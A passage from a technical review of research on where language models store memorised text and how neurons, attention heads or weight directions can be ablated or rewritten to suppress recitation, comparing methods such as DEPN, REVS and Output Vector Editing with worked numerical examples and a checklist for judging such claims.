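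| Sums, Llama 3.2 3B | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The same units still worked in 55% to 77% of cases when the researchers repeated Llama's fine-tuning with a different random seed. Transfer between tasks was weaker. Units found with sums switched the colour task from recall to reasoning in 65.9% of cases, but units found with colours did the same for sums in only 15.4%.

Huang and colleagues compared these results with shifts to random units, which never produced the intended behaviour. But the random shifts made the model give neither answer every time, so they seem to have broken it. The researchers drew the random shifts from a range set by the largest shift in the real intervention, and most real shifts were presumably smaller. Random shifts of the same sizes as the real ones would have been a fairer comparison, especially as just reordering a prompt could switch the model's behaviour.

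Their "neurons" also differ from those in the rest of this section. They are entries of the vector that comes out after the feed-forward layer, and each entry sums contributions from all of the layer's neurons. The study is reasonable evidence that recall and reasoning produce different activations in a model's later layers. It does not identify feed-forward neurons, and because it uses the same shift for all ten number pairs, it cannot separate one memorised item from another.

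### A checklist for judging a claimed find

A claim to have found the neurons behind a passage should come with the following tests:

1. Ablate an equal number of other neurons, taken from the same layers. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, so also use neurons with similar activations and neurons that the same method selected for a different passage. If the intervention shifts activations instead of zeroing them, the control shifts should be the same size.

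2. Measure the loss on similar text that the model has not memorised. If the ablation raises the loss by 2 on a memorised news paragraph and by 1.5 on unseen news paragraphs, most of the effect is general damage. Eichin and colleagues set a good example by also matching their controls for how often the text occurred in training.

3. Test other memorised passages, including closely related ones, and report the worst cases as well as the average. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete at 0.5% lowered accuracy on the 99 other passages by an average of 4.8 points. That average would be the same if every passage lost a little or if five lost almost everything.

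4. Repeat the ablation with several numbers of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete's effect on the target was 7.7 times its effect on other passages when it removed 0.1% of neurons, but only 3.9 times when it removed 0.5%. A single setting would have hidden how quickly the selection became less specific.

5. Test prompts that played no part in selecting the neurons. Chang and colleagues used the same prompt and continuation for both steps, so their results do not show whether the model could still recite a passage from another starting point. A tester could begin halfway through the passage, or use a longer or shorter prompt, after checking that the unedited model continues correctly from there.

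## Checking whether the memory lies outside feed-forward neurons

A group of neurons could pass all five of these tests without storing the passage. The tests show that the neurons matter for reciting it, but the wording might be stored in attention heads that feed the neurons their input, or in weight patterns that run across thousands of neurons. The model may also produce some of the wording through its general ability to predict text.

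### Telling a trigger from a store

At each token position, an attention head writes a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones to the residual stream. To recite a passage, the model has to gather enough of the prompt to identify the passage, and then some component must raise the score of the next word. Ablating a component involved in either step stops the recitation, so ablation alone can't show which step the component performs.

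In the toy layer from the first section, the vector at "is" was (2, 1). Suppose an attention head contributed (1, 1) of this by copying information from "Burkina Faso". Without the head, the vector is (1, 0), the activation of neuron 1 falls from 3 to 1, and the probability of "Ouagadougou" falls from 84% to 38%. To test whether the head stores the capital's name or acts through the neuron, an experimenter can leave the head out and set the neuron's activation back to 3. The probability then rises to 82%, so the head works almost entirely through the neuron. If the head had written the vector for "Ouagadougou" directly to the residual stream, restoring the neuron would have made little difference.

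Researchers call this technique activation patching, because it copies an activation from one run of the model into another. None of the attention studies below used it to restore individual feed-forward neurons, so they do not show what those neurons contribute.

### Heads that respond to rare words

The best-known evidence for attention's role in memorisation comes from Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, 50 tokens from each paragraph and checked whether it recited the next 50. They then compared the 442 paragraphs it recited exactly with 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

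They first measured gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the loss on a paragraph. They report larger gradients in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for others, although the figure's caption gives the opposite result. In either case, a large gradient shows where a change would disrupt the recitation, which may not be where the model stores the wording.

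They then looked for weights that would make the model forget a memorised paragraph without changing how it continues other text. The weights of one attention head in the second layer stood out. Ten training steps on the 0.1% of the model's weights with the largest gradients cut the average exact match on memorised paragraphs from 50 tokens to 26.8, about the same as training all the weights. Training a random 0.1% left the match at 49.8. On other text, the model still produced about 45 of its original 50 tokens in all three cases.

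The head in the second layer attends mostly to rare tokens. Across 1,000 paragraphs, the correlation between its attention to a token and the token's frequency was −0.97. Replacing a rare word in the prompt can greatly shorten the match. In one memorised prompt, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened it by 45 tokens, far more than the average of 12 for replacing one token in memorised paragraphs. The average for other paragraphs was 33.

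Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use that set to look up the rest. If so, the attention head works like an index, and feed-forward neurons could still hold the wording. An index would also explain why Eichin and colleagues could stop smaller Pythia models from reproducing dozens of unrelated passages by ablating a single head in the first layer.

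Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, found that attention in late blocks also plays a role. They changed one block at a time, making every position attend only to itself and leaving the feed-forward layer unchanged. Changing a block in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced recitation with little loss on standard benchmarks. Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but the effect was weaker in the larger ones. Changing an early block stopped the model from writing coherent text, so the method can't show whether early attention has a special role in memorisation. Early heads could identify a passage while later heads bring information about it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Menta and colleagues did not test feed-forward layers, so their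 results don't show which type of layer matters more.

### Removing hundreds of heads at once

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed between a quarter and three-fifths of all attention heads from three models. They trained an on-off gate for each head, much as Slimming trains a mask value for each neuron, to minimise:

max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ × (sum of the gate values)

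The first term is zero unless removing heads makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the second rewards closing gates. For the main results, the ordinary text was WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, with separate parts for training the gates and for testing. The table shows how many memorised passages the models still recited, with prompts and continuations of 32 tokens. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of heads at random.

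| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity before and after | Passages still recited | Perplexity, random heads | Passages still recited, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08, 9.16 | 473 of 5,540 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56, 7.32 | 2,875 of 20,000 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90, 6.73 | 3,500 of 20,000 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

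Removing random heads stopped nearly as much recitation as removing the selected ones, and slightly more in GPT-2 XL. The choice of heads therefore mainly affected how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text. There is little evidence here that the selected heads store passages, especially since they were chosen without using any memorised passages. A simpler explanation is that exact recitation needs small contributions from many heads, and that one wrong token in 32 is enough for a passage to count as forgotten.

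The lower perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tested each pruned model only on the benchmark that had guided the pruning. When they guided the pruning with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates removed 249 heads from Pythia-2.8B. The model then recited 6,995 passages, and its perplexity on LAMBADA rose slightly, from 17.35 to 17.51. The effect on other kinds of text is unknown. The LAMBADA control for GPT-2 XL also seems to contain an error, because it lists exactly the same numbers of recited passages as the WikiText control even though it removed 171 fewer heads.

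Pruning also reduced the models' confidence in memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. A gap of 8.79 means odds of about 6,600 to 1 for the top token over the second, and a gap of 3.60 means about 37 to 1. This drop could happen whether the heads signalled to feed-forward neurons which passage to continue or supplied the words themselves. The second possibility is realistic because Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers can store nearly as much as models with them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their explanation as correlational and leave the feed-forward layers to future work.

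### Starting a passage and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) tried to separate the step that starts a recitation from the steps that continue it. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorised text. One such prompt ends with "is a South Korean fencer". The memorised text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who".

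For the starting step, they paired each of these prompts with a similar one, about a different person, for which the model does predict the memorised token. For the continuing step, they added one token to the shortened prompt: the memorised one in the first version, and the model's own choice in the second. In each case they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers that accounts for the difference between the two prompts. They scored each circuit by:

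faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

b and b′ are the whole model's results on the first and second prompts, and m is the result when only the circuit carries information from the first prompt and all other connections carry information from the second. If the memorised word scores 10 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, a circuit that gives it 9.6 has a faithfulness of (9.6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.95.

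Lasy and colleagues found that a circuit of 141 connections, out of about 32,500, was enough for the model to start reciting memorised text, and a circuit of 14 was enough for it to continue. The larger circuit also controlled continuation: feeding it information from the wrong prompt cut the model's rate of choosing the memorised token from 97% to about 12%. The smaller circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the starting step. The researchers suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model recites, while the stored text is spread more widely through the model.

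The 14 connections may have little to do with memory. The two prompts for the continuing step differ only in their last token, so any connections that carry that token's identity could switch the model from one path to the other. This would also explain why the same circuit could stop recitation of program code, emails and web pages. Starting a recitation was much harder, and on web pages the circuit raised the rate of choosing the memorised token from 5.2% to 23.8% at most. Both circuits also did badly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt.

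A trigger of this kind is compatible with the memory being stored in neurons. Each feed-forward layer is a single unit in the circuits, so they can't show which of its neurons take part.

### Weight directions that cross many neurons

The memorised wording might also be stored in feed-forward weights without belonging to particular neurons. In the work described in the second section, Merullo and colleagues reduced recitation by removing weight directions that each combine many neurons. They removed the directions along which the loss curves least on average.

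Suppose a model has memorised 100 passages. One weight direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average curvature is 1. Each passage also has its own direction, with a curvature of 20 on that passage and 0 on the other 99, so its average is 0.2. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore stop the model from reciting the passages while preserving its grammar.

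Measuring curvature for every pair of weights would take far too much computation. Merullo and colleagues approximated it, using about 20 million tokens of text, in four steps:

1. For each weight matrix, find the main patterns in the inputs it receives and in the gradients at its output.
2. Pair every input pattern with every gradient pattern. Each pair defines one weight direction, and its estimated curvature is the strength of the first pattern times the strength of the second.
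3. Keep the directions with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total.
4. Set the weights' components along all the other directions to zero.

The researchers edited only the neurons' input weights, the kᵢ and gᵢ of the first section, and left their output vectors unchanged. The edit may therefore stop a memorised passage from activating the right neurons without changing what those neurons would output if activated. The researchers do not claim to have removed the memories completely.

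Removing a direction has a different effect from removing a neuron. Suppose two plain neurons have input weights (2, 1) and (2, −1). Ordinary text produces the input (1, 0), which gives both neurons an activation of 2. A memorised passage produces (0, 1), which activates only the first neuron. Removing that neuron would stop the response to the passage but also remove half the response to ordinary text. Removing the direction in which the neurons' input weights differ changes both sets of weights to (2, 0). The passage then activates neither neuron, and ordinary text still gives both an activation of 2.

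The table compares the edit on OLMo-2 7B with BalancedSubnet, the weight-masking method from the previous section, applied to the same model. The researchers trained BalancedSubnet on passages from the same source as those in the first row. The second row covers well-known historical quotations that neither method had used.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
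| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on general text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |

The curvature edit was much better at suppressing memorised text that nobody had listed in advance, but it did far more damage to facts and arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't say whether arithmetic depends on the removed directions because the model has memorised sums or because exact calculation needs precise mechanisms that the model rarely uses for other text.

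Measuring curvature may not be necessary. A simpler edit, which used no data and removed the weakest components of the weight matrices in a single layer, reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5.

These results count against the idea that each passage is stored in a few dedicated neurons, but not against storage in feed-forward layers. They don't show that directions work better than neurons for removing a chosen passage, because Merullo and colleagues did not test a method that ablates whole neurons, and their edit suppresses recitation in general. A fair comparison would run the curvature edit and Chang and colleagues' neuron methods on the same model, with the same target passages and the same limit on perplexity.

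### What general language ability contributes

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues measured how much of a recited passage a model could have predicted without seeing it in training. They trained two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on almost identical data, but only one copy saw the sequences to be memorised. The other was the control. When each model had 160 million parameters, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the 2,000 memorised tokens they analysed.

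How much a model memorises also depends on how good it already is. Models trained from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of repetitions, even when the researchers had randomly shuffled the tokens. They usually memorised the original text better than the shuffled version.

The researchers tested which memorised tokens depend on the prompt by replacing the model's internal state at one prompt token and one layer with a state from unrelated text. Some memorised tokens changed, but others stayed the same after every replacement. Those tokens often depended on nearby text instead, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one.

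The most informative experiment copied internal states from the treatment model into the control. Copying the state at one layer could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. For each layer, the researchers then asked how much of this effect depended on weights that had been trained on the passage:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each *p* is the share of cases in which the control produces the next memorised token. For p_out, the control receives the output of the treatment model's layer. For p_in, it receives only that layer's input and processes it with its own weights. For p_none, it receives neither. If the three values are 50%, 30% and 10%, R is (30 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.5, so processing the input with a layer that was never trained on the passage gives half the gain over p_none that the treatment layer's output gives.

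R was above 0.5 for most layers. It was lowest, at about 0.3, in two feed-forward layers and two attention layers lower in the network, which Huang and colleagues think probably hold memorised information. They present their findings as a challenge to the view that recitation comes from specific weights. But the low values in the two feed-forward layers are some of the better evidence that these layers store part of a passage, although attention also stores part of it and recitation relies heavily on general language ability. The result covers only the next token in a very small model.

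To test a claimed group of neurons with the same design, an experimenter could copy only their weights from the treatment model into the control and give the control the prompt. If the control then predicts memorised tokens that it previously got wrong, and copying an equal number of other neurons has no such effect, the group holds information about the passage. If nothing changes, the neurons may still hold the wording but lack the input that activates them. The experimenter could check this by copying the attention weights as well.

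## Suppressing a passage by changing neurons in a trained model

After finding candidate neurons for a passage, an engineer can set them to zero, remove some of their weights, or rewrite their output vectors. Zeroing neuron *i* removes its contribution, aᵢvᵢ, on every input. Rewriting keeps the activation aᵢ but replaces vᵢ, so the neuron could in principle stop promoting one word and still promote others. Any of these edits can stop the model from reciting the passage without erasing information about it elsewhere in the model.

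### Setting neurons to zero

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) zeroed neurons in BERT to stop it from revealing phone numbers. They first trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron, then looked for "privacy neurons" with a version of integrated gradients that adds up a neuron's effect on all the tokens of a phone number, whereas the knowledge-neuron method handles only one token. To treat many numbers at once, they found the highest-scoring neurons for each number and zeroed those that came up most often.

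They measured the risk of a leak by ranking all possible phone numbers by the probability the model gives them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the real one)

Zeroing 200 of BERT's 36,864 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. If there were 10 million possible numbers, this drop would move a real phone number from about 180th to about 11,400th in the model's ranking. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.11.

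The controls make this result less impressive. Zeroing 200 random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, more than half the drop produced by the targeted edit. A BERT model not trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edited model still strongly favoured the real numbers. The edit's effect also depended on the prompt. In a test on numbers that had followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell by 2.75 with that prompt but by only 0.45 with "My phone number is". A drop of 0.45 offers little protection, although Wu and colleagues present the result as evidence of robustness because exposure fell with every prompt. When they zeroed 2,000 neurons to suppress 1,000 phone numbers, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81.

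### Removing selected weights

A mask over individual weights can remove a few of a neuron's thousands of weights and keep the rest. BalancedSubnet, a method by Sakarvadia and colleagues, trains such a mask with a penalty for selecting weights that are important for predicting other text. Suppose removing weight A would raise the loss by 2.0 on the memorised passages and 1.5 on ordinary text, while removing weight B would raise it by 1.8 and 0.1. A search based only on the memorised passages would select A, but BalancedSubnet would select B because of the penalty.

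BalancedSubnet is also fast, taking about four minutes on Pythia-6.9B. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared it with further training in their small four-layer language model. Five more passes over the text without the planted errors removed every memorised error and lowered perplexity from 56.9 to 51.7. BalancedSubnet also removed every error, with a perplexity of 57.2. They rejected further training because it took an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet, but they did not try it on Pythia. A developer who still has the training data might accept the longer training time for a better model.

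Masking weights can't target a particular word, because a single output weight affects one entry of the residual stream, and the scores of nearly all words depend on that entry.

### Lowering a word's rank

*REVS* (2024), a method by Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, edits neurons word by word. The dot products of a neuron's output vector with every word's vector rank the words by how strongly the neuron promotes them. Suppose a word from a private address ranks 12th out of 50,000. REVS lowers that word's score, converts the full list of scores back into an output vector, and checks the word's new rank. The conversion is approximate because the vector has far fewer entries than the list, so REVS adjusts the size of the change and repeats the process until the rank falls within a chosen range. In the published settings for one model, the range for a neuron is 30,000th to 45,000th.

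In its original tests, REVS suppressed real private information better than six other methods and was more resistant to attempts to extract it. However, it needs many edits, with an average of 376 per passage in a later test on OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data.

### Confirming that the model recites the passage

That test comes from *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method also rewrites output vectors, but it finds each new vector in a single calculation and makes far fewer edits.

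They first looked for passages that OLMo-7B recites. They ran the model over 10 million sentences from its training data and had it predict every token from the correct preceding text. From each sentence they kept the 20-token stretch where the predictions best matched the original, if the match was good enough. This produced 6,831 candidates. They then gave the model only the text before each stretch and had it generate the next 20 tokens by greedy decoding. 634 candidates (9.3%) passed this second test, and the model reproduced 336 of those word for word.

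The model's text had to reach a BLEU score of 0.75 to pass. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two texts overlap in sequences of one to four tokens.

The first screen let through so many false candidates because it corrects the model after every mistake. A model that predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, independently, has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row. Without the second check, an edit that changed nothing would have seemed to suppress 91% of the candidates.

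### Choosing layers and neurons

For each passage, the procedure is:

1. Choose a position in the continuation, skipping common function words, punctuation and single letters. The token at that position is the target.
2. For each feed-forward layer, divide the score that the layer's output gives the target by the highest score it gives any word. Keep up to five layers where this ratio is above 0.2.
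3. In each of these layers, take the five neurons whose contributions aᵢvᵢ are closest to the residual stream just after the layer.
4. Keep a neuron only if the target is among the 50 words its output vector raises most or the 50 it lowers most.

Step 4 includes words that the vector lowers because a gated neuron promotes those words when its activation is negative. Only this step links an individual neuron to the target, since step 3 favours neurons that make up a large part of the residual stream regardless of the word. For 49 of the 634 passages, no neuron passed step 4 at the first eligible position. Hakimi and colleagues did not compare this search with Hard Concrete or the other methods that Chang and colleagues tested.

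### Calculating the new output vector

Let u_t be the target's word vector. A neuron's output vector v adds u_t · v to the target's score for each unit of activation. The editor requests a change of δ in this number and no change for any other word. The method then finds the update Δv that comes closest to this request:

minimise (u_t · Δv − δ)² + Σ (u_w · Δv)², summed over all other words w

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

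Δv = δ × M⁻¹u_t, where M is the sum of u_w u_wᵀ over all words, including the target

The target's score changes by only a fraction c of the requested amount:

c = u_tᵀ M⁻¹ u_t

The toy vocabulary from the first section shows why the fraction varies. Its word vectors are (0, 1) for "Ouagadougou", (1, 0) for "the" and (0.5, 0) for "Paris". M then has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the fractions are 1 for "Ouagadougou", 0.8 for "the" and 0.2 for "Paris". No other word shares the direction of "Ouagadougou", so an edit can change its score without changing the others. "Paris" has the same direction as "the" but a shorter vector. If the editor asks for a change of −10 in the score of "Paris", the best update is (−4, 0), which lowers the score of "Paris" by 2 and that of "the" by 4.

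The fractions for all the words in a vocabulary add up to the width of the residual stream, which is 2 in the toy example. OLMo-7B has a width of 4,096 and 50,304 word vectors, so its average fraction is about 0.08. Most requests therefore produce only a small part of the requested change.

### When the edit reverses a neuron's effect

Hakimi and colleagues compensate by asking for far more than they need. If a neuron currently adds p to the target's score per unit of activation, they request −20p, with the sign adjusted for neurons whose activation is negative. The requested change is −21p and the realised change is −21cp, so a neuron that had been promoting the target ends up with:

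new contribution = (1 − 21c) × old contribution

The contribution changes sign only if c is greater than 1/21 (about 0.048). Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 1 to the target's score per unit of activation, so it contributes 3.

| Realised fraction c | Requested change per unit | Realised change per unit | New score per unit | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −21 | −0.63 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
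| 0.10 | −21 | −2.10 | −1.10 | −3.30 |

With a fraction of 0.03, the neuron still promotes the target at 37% of its former strength, so setting it to zero would have worked better. With a fraction of 0.10, the neuron suppresses the target slightly more strongly than it used to promote it.

The results on OLMo-7B fit this calculation. When Hakimi and colleagues edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a fraction of at least 0.20. The two groups also differed in their words, contexts and neurons, so the fraction may not explain the whole difference.

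Rare words tend to have low fractions. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its fraction was −0.84 across the positions that the researchers examined while developing the method. The unusual names that make a passage identifiable are therefore among the hardest words for this method to suppress.

### Choosing positions

Changing one token is often not enough to suppress a passage. If an edited model gets one token wrong in the middle of a 20-token passage and then returns to the original text, the BLEU score is still 0.86, above the 0.75 threshold for counting the passage as recited. Two wrong tokens that are far apart lower the score to 0.71, so the passage no longer counts as recited.

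The main version of Output Vector Editing therefore spreads its changes over several positions. For each eligible position, it estimates how much the edit would lower the selected neurons' contribution to the target and divides this by the size of the weight change. It edits the position with the highest ratio, searches for neurons again in the edited model, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of updates, each of which changes one neuron's output vector.

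Hakimi and colleagues tested how useful this ratio is by allowing edits at only one position, with up to five updates. After the edits, 63.7% of passages were still recoverable when they used the first eligible position, 80.8% when they used the position with the rarest word, and 50.0% when they used the position with the best ratio. In the best-ratio case, only 5.2% of passages could still appear word for word, so a test for exact copies would have greatly overstated how well the edit worked.

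### Results on OLMo-7B

The researchers counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts reached a BLEU score of 0.75. The attempts were one greedy output, five outputs from beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and 15 random samples. The researchers restored the original weights after each passage.

They also checked whether the edit affected other uses of the same words. For each passage, they collected unrelated contexts in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the target words as the next word. The last column of the table shows how often the edited model got these wrong.

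| Method | Updates per passage | Recited with greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 attempts | Other uses of the words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, one position | 2.8 | 41.0% | 63.6% | 7.1% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 14.5% | 24.45% | 19.3% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 19.4 | 1.1% | 2.05% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 12.6% | 32.02% | 4.1% |
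| Zeroing the neurons from the 5-update version | 5.0 | 49.8% | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| Editing random neurons instead | 5.0 | 99.5% | 100% | 0.1% |

Output Vector Editing with five updates left fewer passages recoverable than REVS did, although REVS looked slightly better under greedy decoding. When the researchers increased the number of attempts to 76 on 100 of the passages, the share recoverable rose from 25% to 29% for Output Vector Editing and from 28% to 42% for REVS.

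However, this did much more damage to other uses of the same words. After 20 updates, the model got more than half of the previously correct predictions wrong. In one severe case, a five-update edit cut the probability of "de" after "Quinn Emanuel and Mishcon", part of a list of law firms, from 93% to almost zero. Average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.6 percentage points for either version, so they barely reflected such losses.

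A successful edit can leave much of a passage's style in place. After one edit, the model no longer continued a clause of the United States Constitution with "the Adoption of this Constitution", but wrote about an "Assignment" and an "Assignee" in similar legal language.

The researchers also tried raising another token's score instead of lowering the target's. Raising the score of the end-of-text token left only 18.1% of passages recoverable with five updates, but the model then stopped writing within 20 tokens in 90% of cases. Judged only by the number of recitations, this edit would have ranked above the one that let the model continue.

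The comparison with REVS has some limits. Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of the 634 passages while developing their own method, did not tune REVS for each model, and had it edit one word per passage, although its original version edits two. About 91% of the five-update version's changes were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, with 44% in the final layer. Changing late layers suits an edit meant to change the output, but it leaves earlier layers largely as they were, and the researchers do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

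### Many edits in one model

A developer who receives many deletion requests would have to keep every edit. Hakimi and colleagues tested this by applying edits for 100 passages to OLMo-7B one after another, without restoring the weights in between. They repeated the experiment with the same passages in three different orders. The unedited model had a perplexity of 16.59 on Wikipedia text.

| | Up to 5 updates | Up to 20 updates | REVS |
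|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in perplexity after 10 passages | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| After 50 passages | 1.30 | 3.21 | 0.98 |
| After 100 passages | 52.88 | 255.17 | 2.10 |
| Lowest and highest rise after 100 passages | 1.51 to 107.65 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 1.24 to 2.60 |
| Passages still recoverable after 100 | 3.7% | 0.3% | 26.0% |

Output Vector Editing worked fairly well for 50 passages, but editing more badly damaged the model when the passages were edited in certain orders. In the worst case, perplexity reached 764 and accuracy on factual questions fell from 63.5% to 36.5%. The low recovery rates after 100 passages partly reflect this damage, because a model that can barely write English can't reproduce much memorised text. With five updates per passage, the order that did the least damage left 9% of passages recoverable, compared with 1% for each of the other two.

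After 100 passages, the five-update version had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS had, even though it made far fewer updates.

Repeated edits to the same neuron may be part of the cause. Each edit requests a negative effect 20 times the size of the neuron's current effect on the target, so an edit that overshoots makes the next request larger. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a word's score per unit of activation, and only 30% of each requested change is realised. The first edit changes the neuron's effect to 1 − 6.3 = −5.3. If a later passage contains the same word and the method selects the neuron again, the requested effect is −106 and the actual effect becomes about −35.5. The order of the passages would then matter, because each edit changes which neurons and positions the method selects next. Limiting the total change to each neuron would be a simple way to test this explanation.

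### Results on other models

Hakimi and colleagues applied the same settings to three other models, OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B. Llama2-7B's training data are not public, so they used passages that the model could recite from a similar collection. The table also gives the average realised fraction, which is the model's width divided by its vocabulary size.

| Model | Average realised fraction | Recoverable, up to 5 updates | Recoverable, up to 20 updates | Recoverable, REVS |
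|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.081 | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.128 | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.041 | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% |
| SmolLM-360M | 0.020 | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% |

REVS left fewer passages recoverable in all three additional models. The realised fraction probably explains part of this. In the two small models, the average fraction is below 1/21, so for a typical word the edit only weakens the neurons' support for the target. A larger request might help but risks more damage. The fraction can't explain everything, since Llama2-7B has a higher average than OLMo-7B but worse results.

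On Llama2-7B, a single REVS edit raised the model's average loss on Wikipedia text by 0.87, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The 20-update version of Output Vector Editing raised the loss by less than 0.001 and left only four percentage points more of the passages recoverable than REVS did, so it was arguably the better edit. The published REVS settings also use target ranks that exceed Llama2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Adjusting these ranks reduced the rise in loss to 0.56 but left 21.3% of passages recoverable.

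### Is zeroing too crude?

The main argument for rewriting output vectors is that, under superposition, zeroing a neuron also disturbs unrelated features. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a vision-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Hakimi and colleagues also zeroed the same neurons they had edited, and the results only partly support this argument. Zeroing disturbed the model's predictions on random text more than three times as much as rewriting did, which fits the idea that the neurons had other functions. But both effects were tiny, with the loss on Wikipedia text rising by 0.003 after zeroing and 0.001 after rewriting. Zeroing also did much less damage than rewriting to other uses of the target words.

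The main problem with zeroing five neurons was therefore that it was too weak. Zeroing can only remove a neuron's support for the target, whereas rewriting its output vector often makes the neuron suppress the target. A fairer test of whether preserving a neuron's other functions helps would be to multiply its whole output vector by a negative number, chosen to suppress the target as strongly as the rewritten vector does. If this harmed the model's predictions on other text no more than rewriting does, superposition would matter little for edits of this size.

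Zeroing becomes crude when it involves thousands of neurons, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, where it raised perplexity.

### If most neurons have one main job

Several studies from late 2026 dispute the idea that neurons usually mix unrelated features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron can have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this view, many apparent mixtures come from a neuron extending its original job. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

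Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count in the audit. The figure is also far from what Ye and colleagues found in their human check, where most neurons had no clear pattern. That check used a smaller model and few texts per neuron, so the difference may come from the methods as much as from the neurons.

Other recent results are consistent with Cammarata's. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons' activations by how other parts of the network produce and use them. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do, and that about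 100 neurons control the model's behaviour on one grammar task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron that adds a single concept can still do so in unrelated contexts. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

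If these findings hold up, people editing a model could better predict side effects. If they knew that a neuron promotes "John", they could check texts about other Johns before editing it, rather than relying on a general benchmark. The case for rewriting a neuron instead of zeroing it would also be weaker, because a neuron with one function has little else to preserve. Reversing the "John" neuron's effect on "John" would harm text about the Gospel more than zeroing the neuron would. This could be one reason why Output Vector Editing does so much damage to other uses of the target words.

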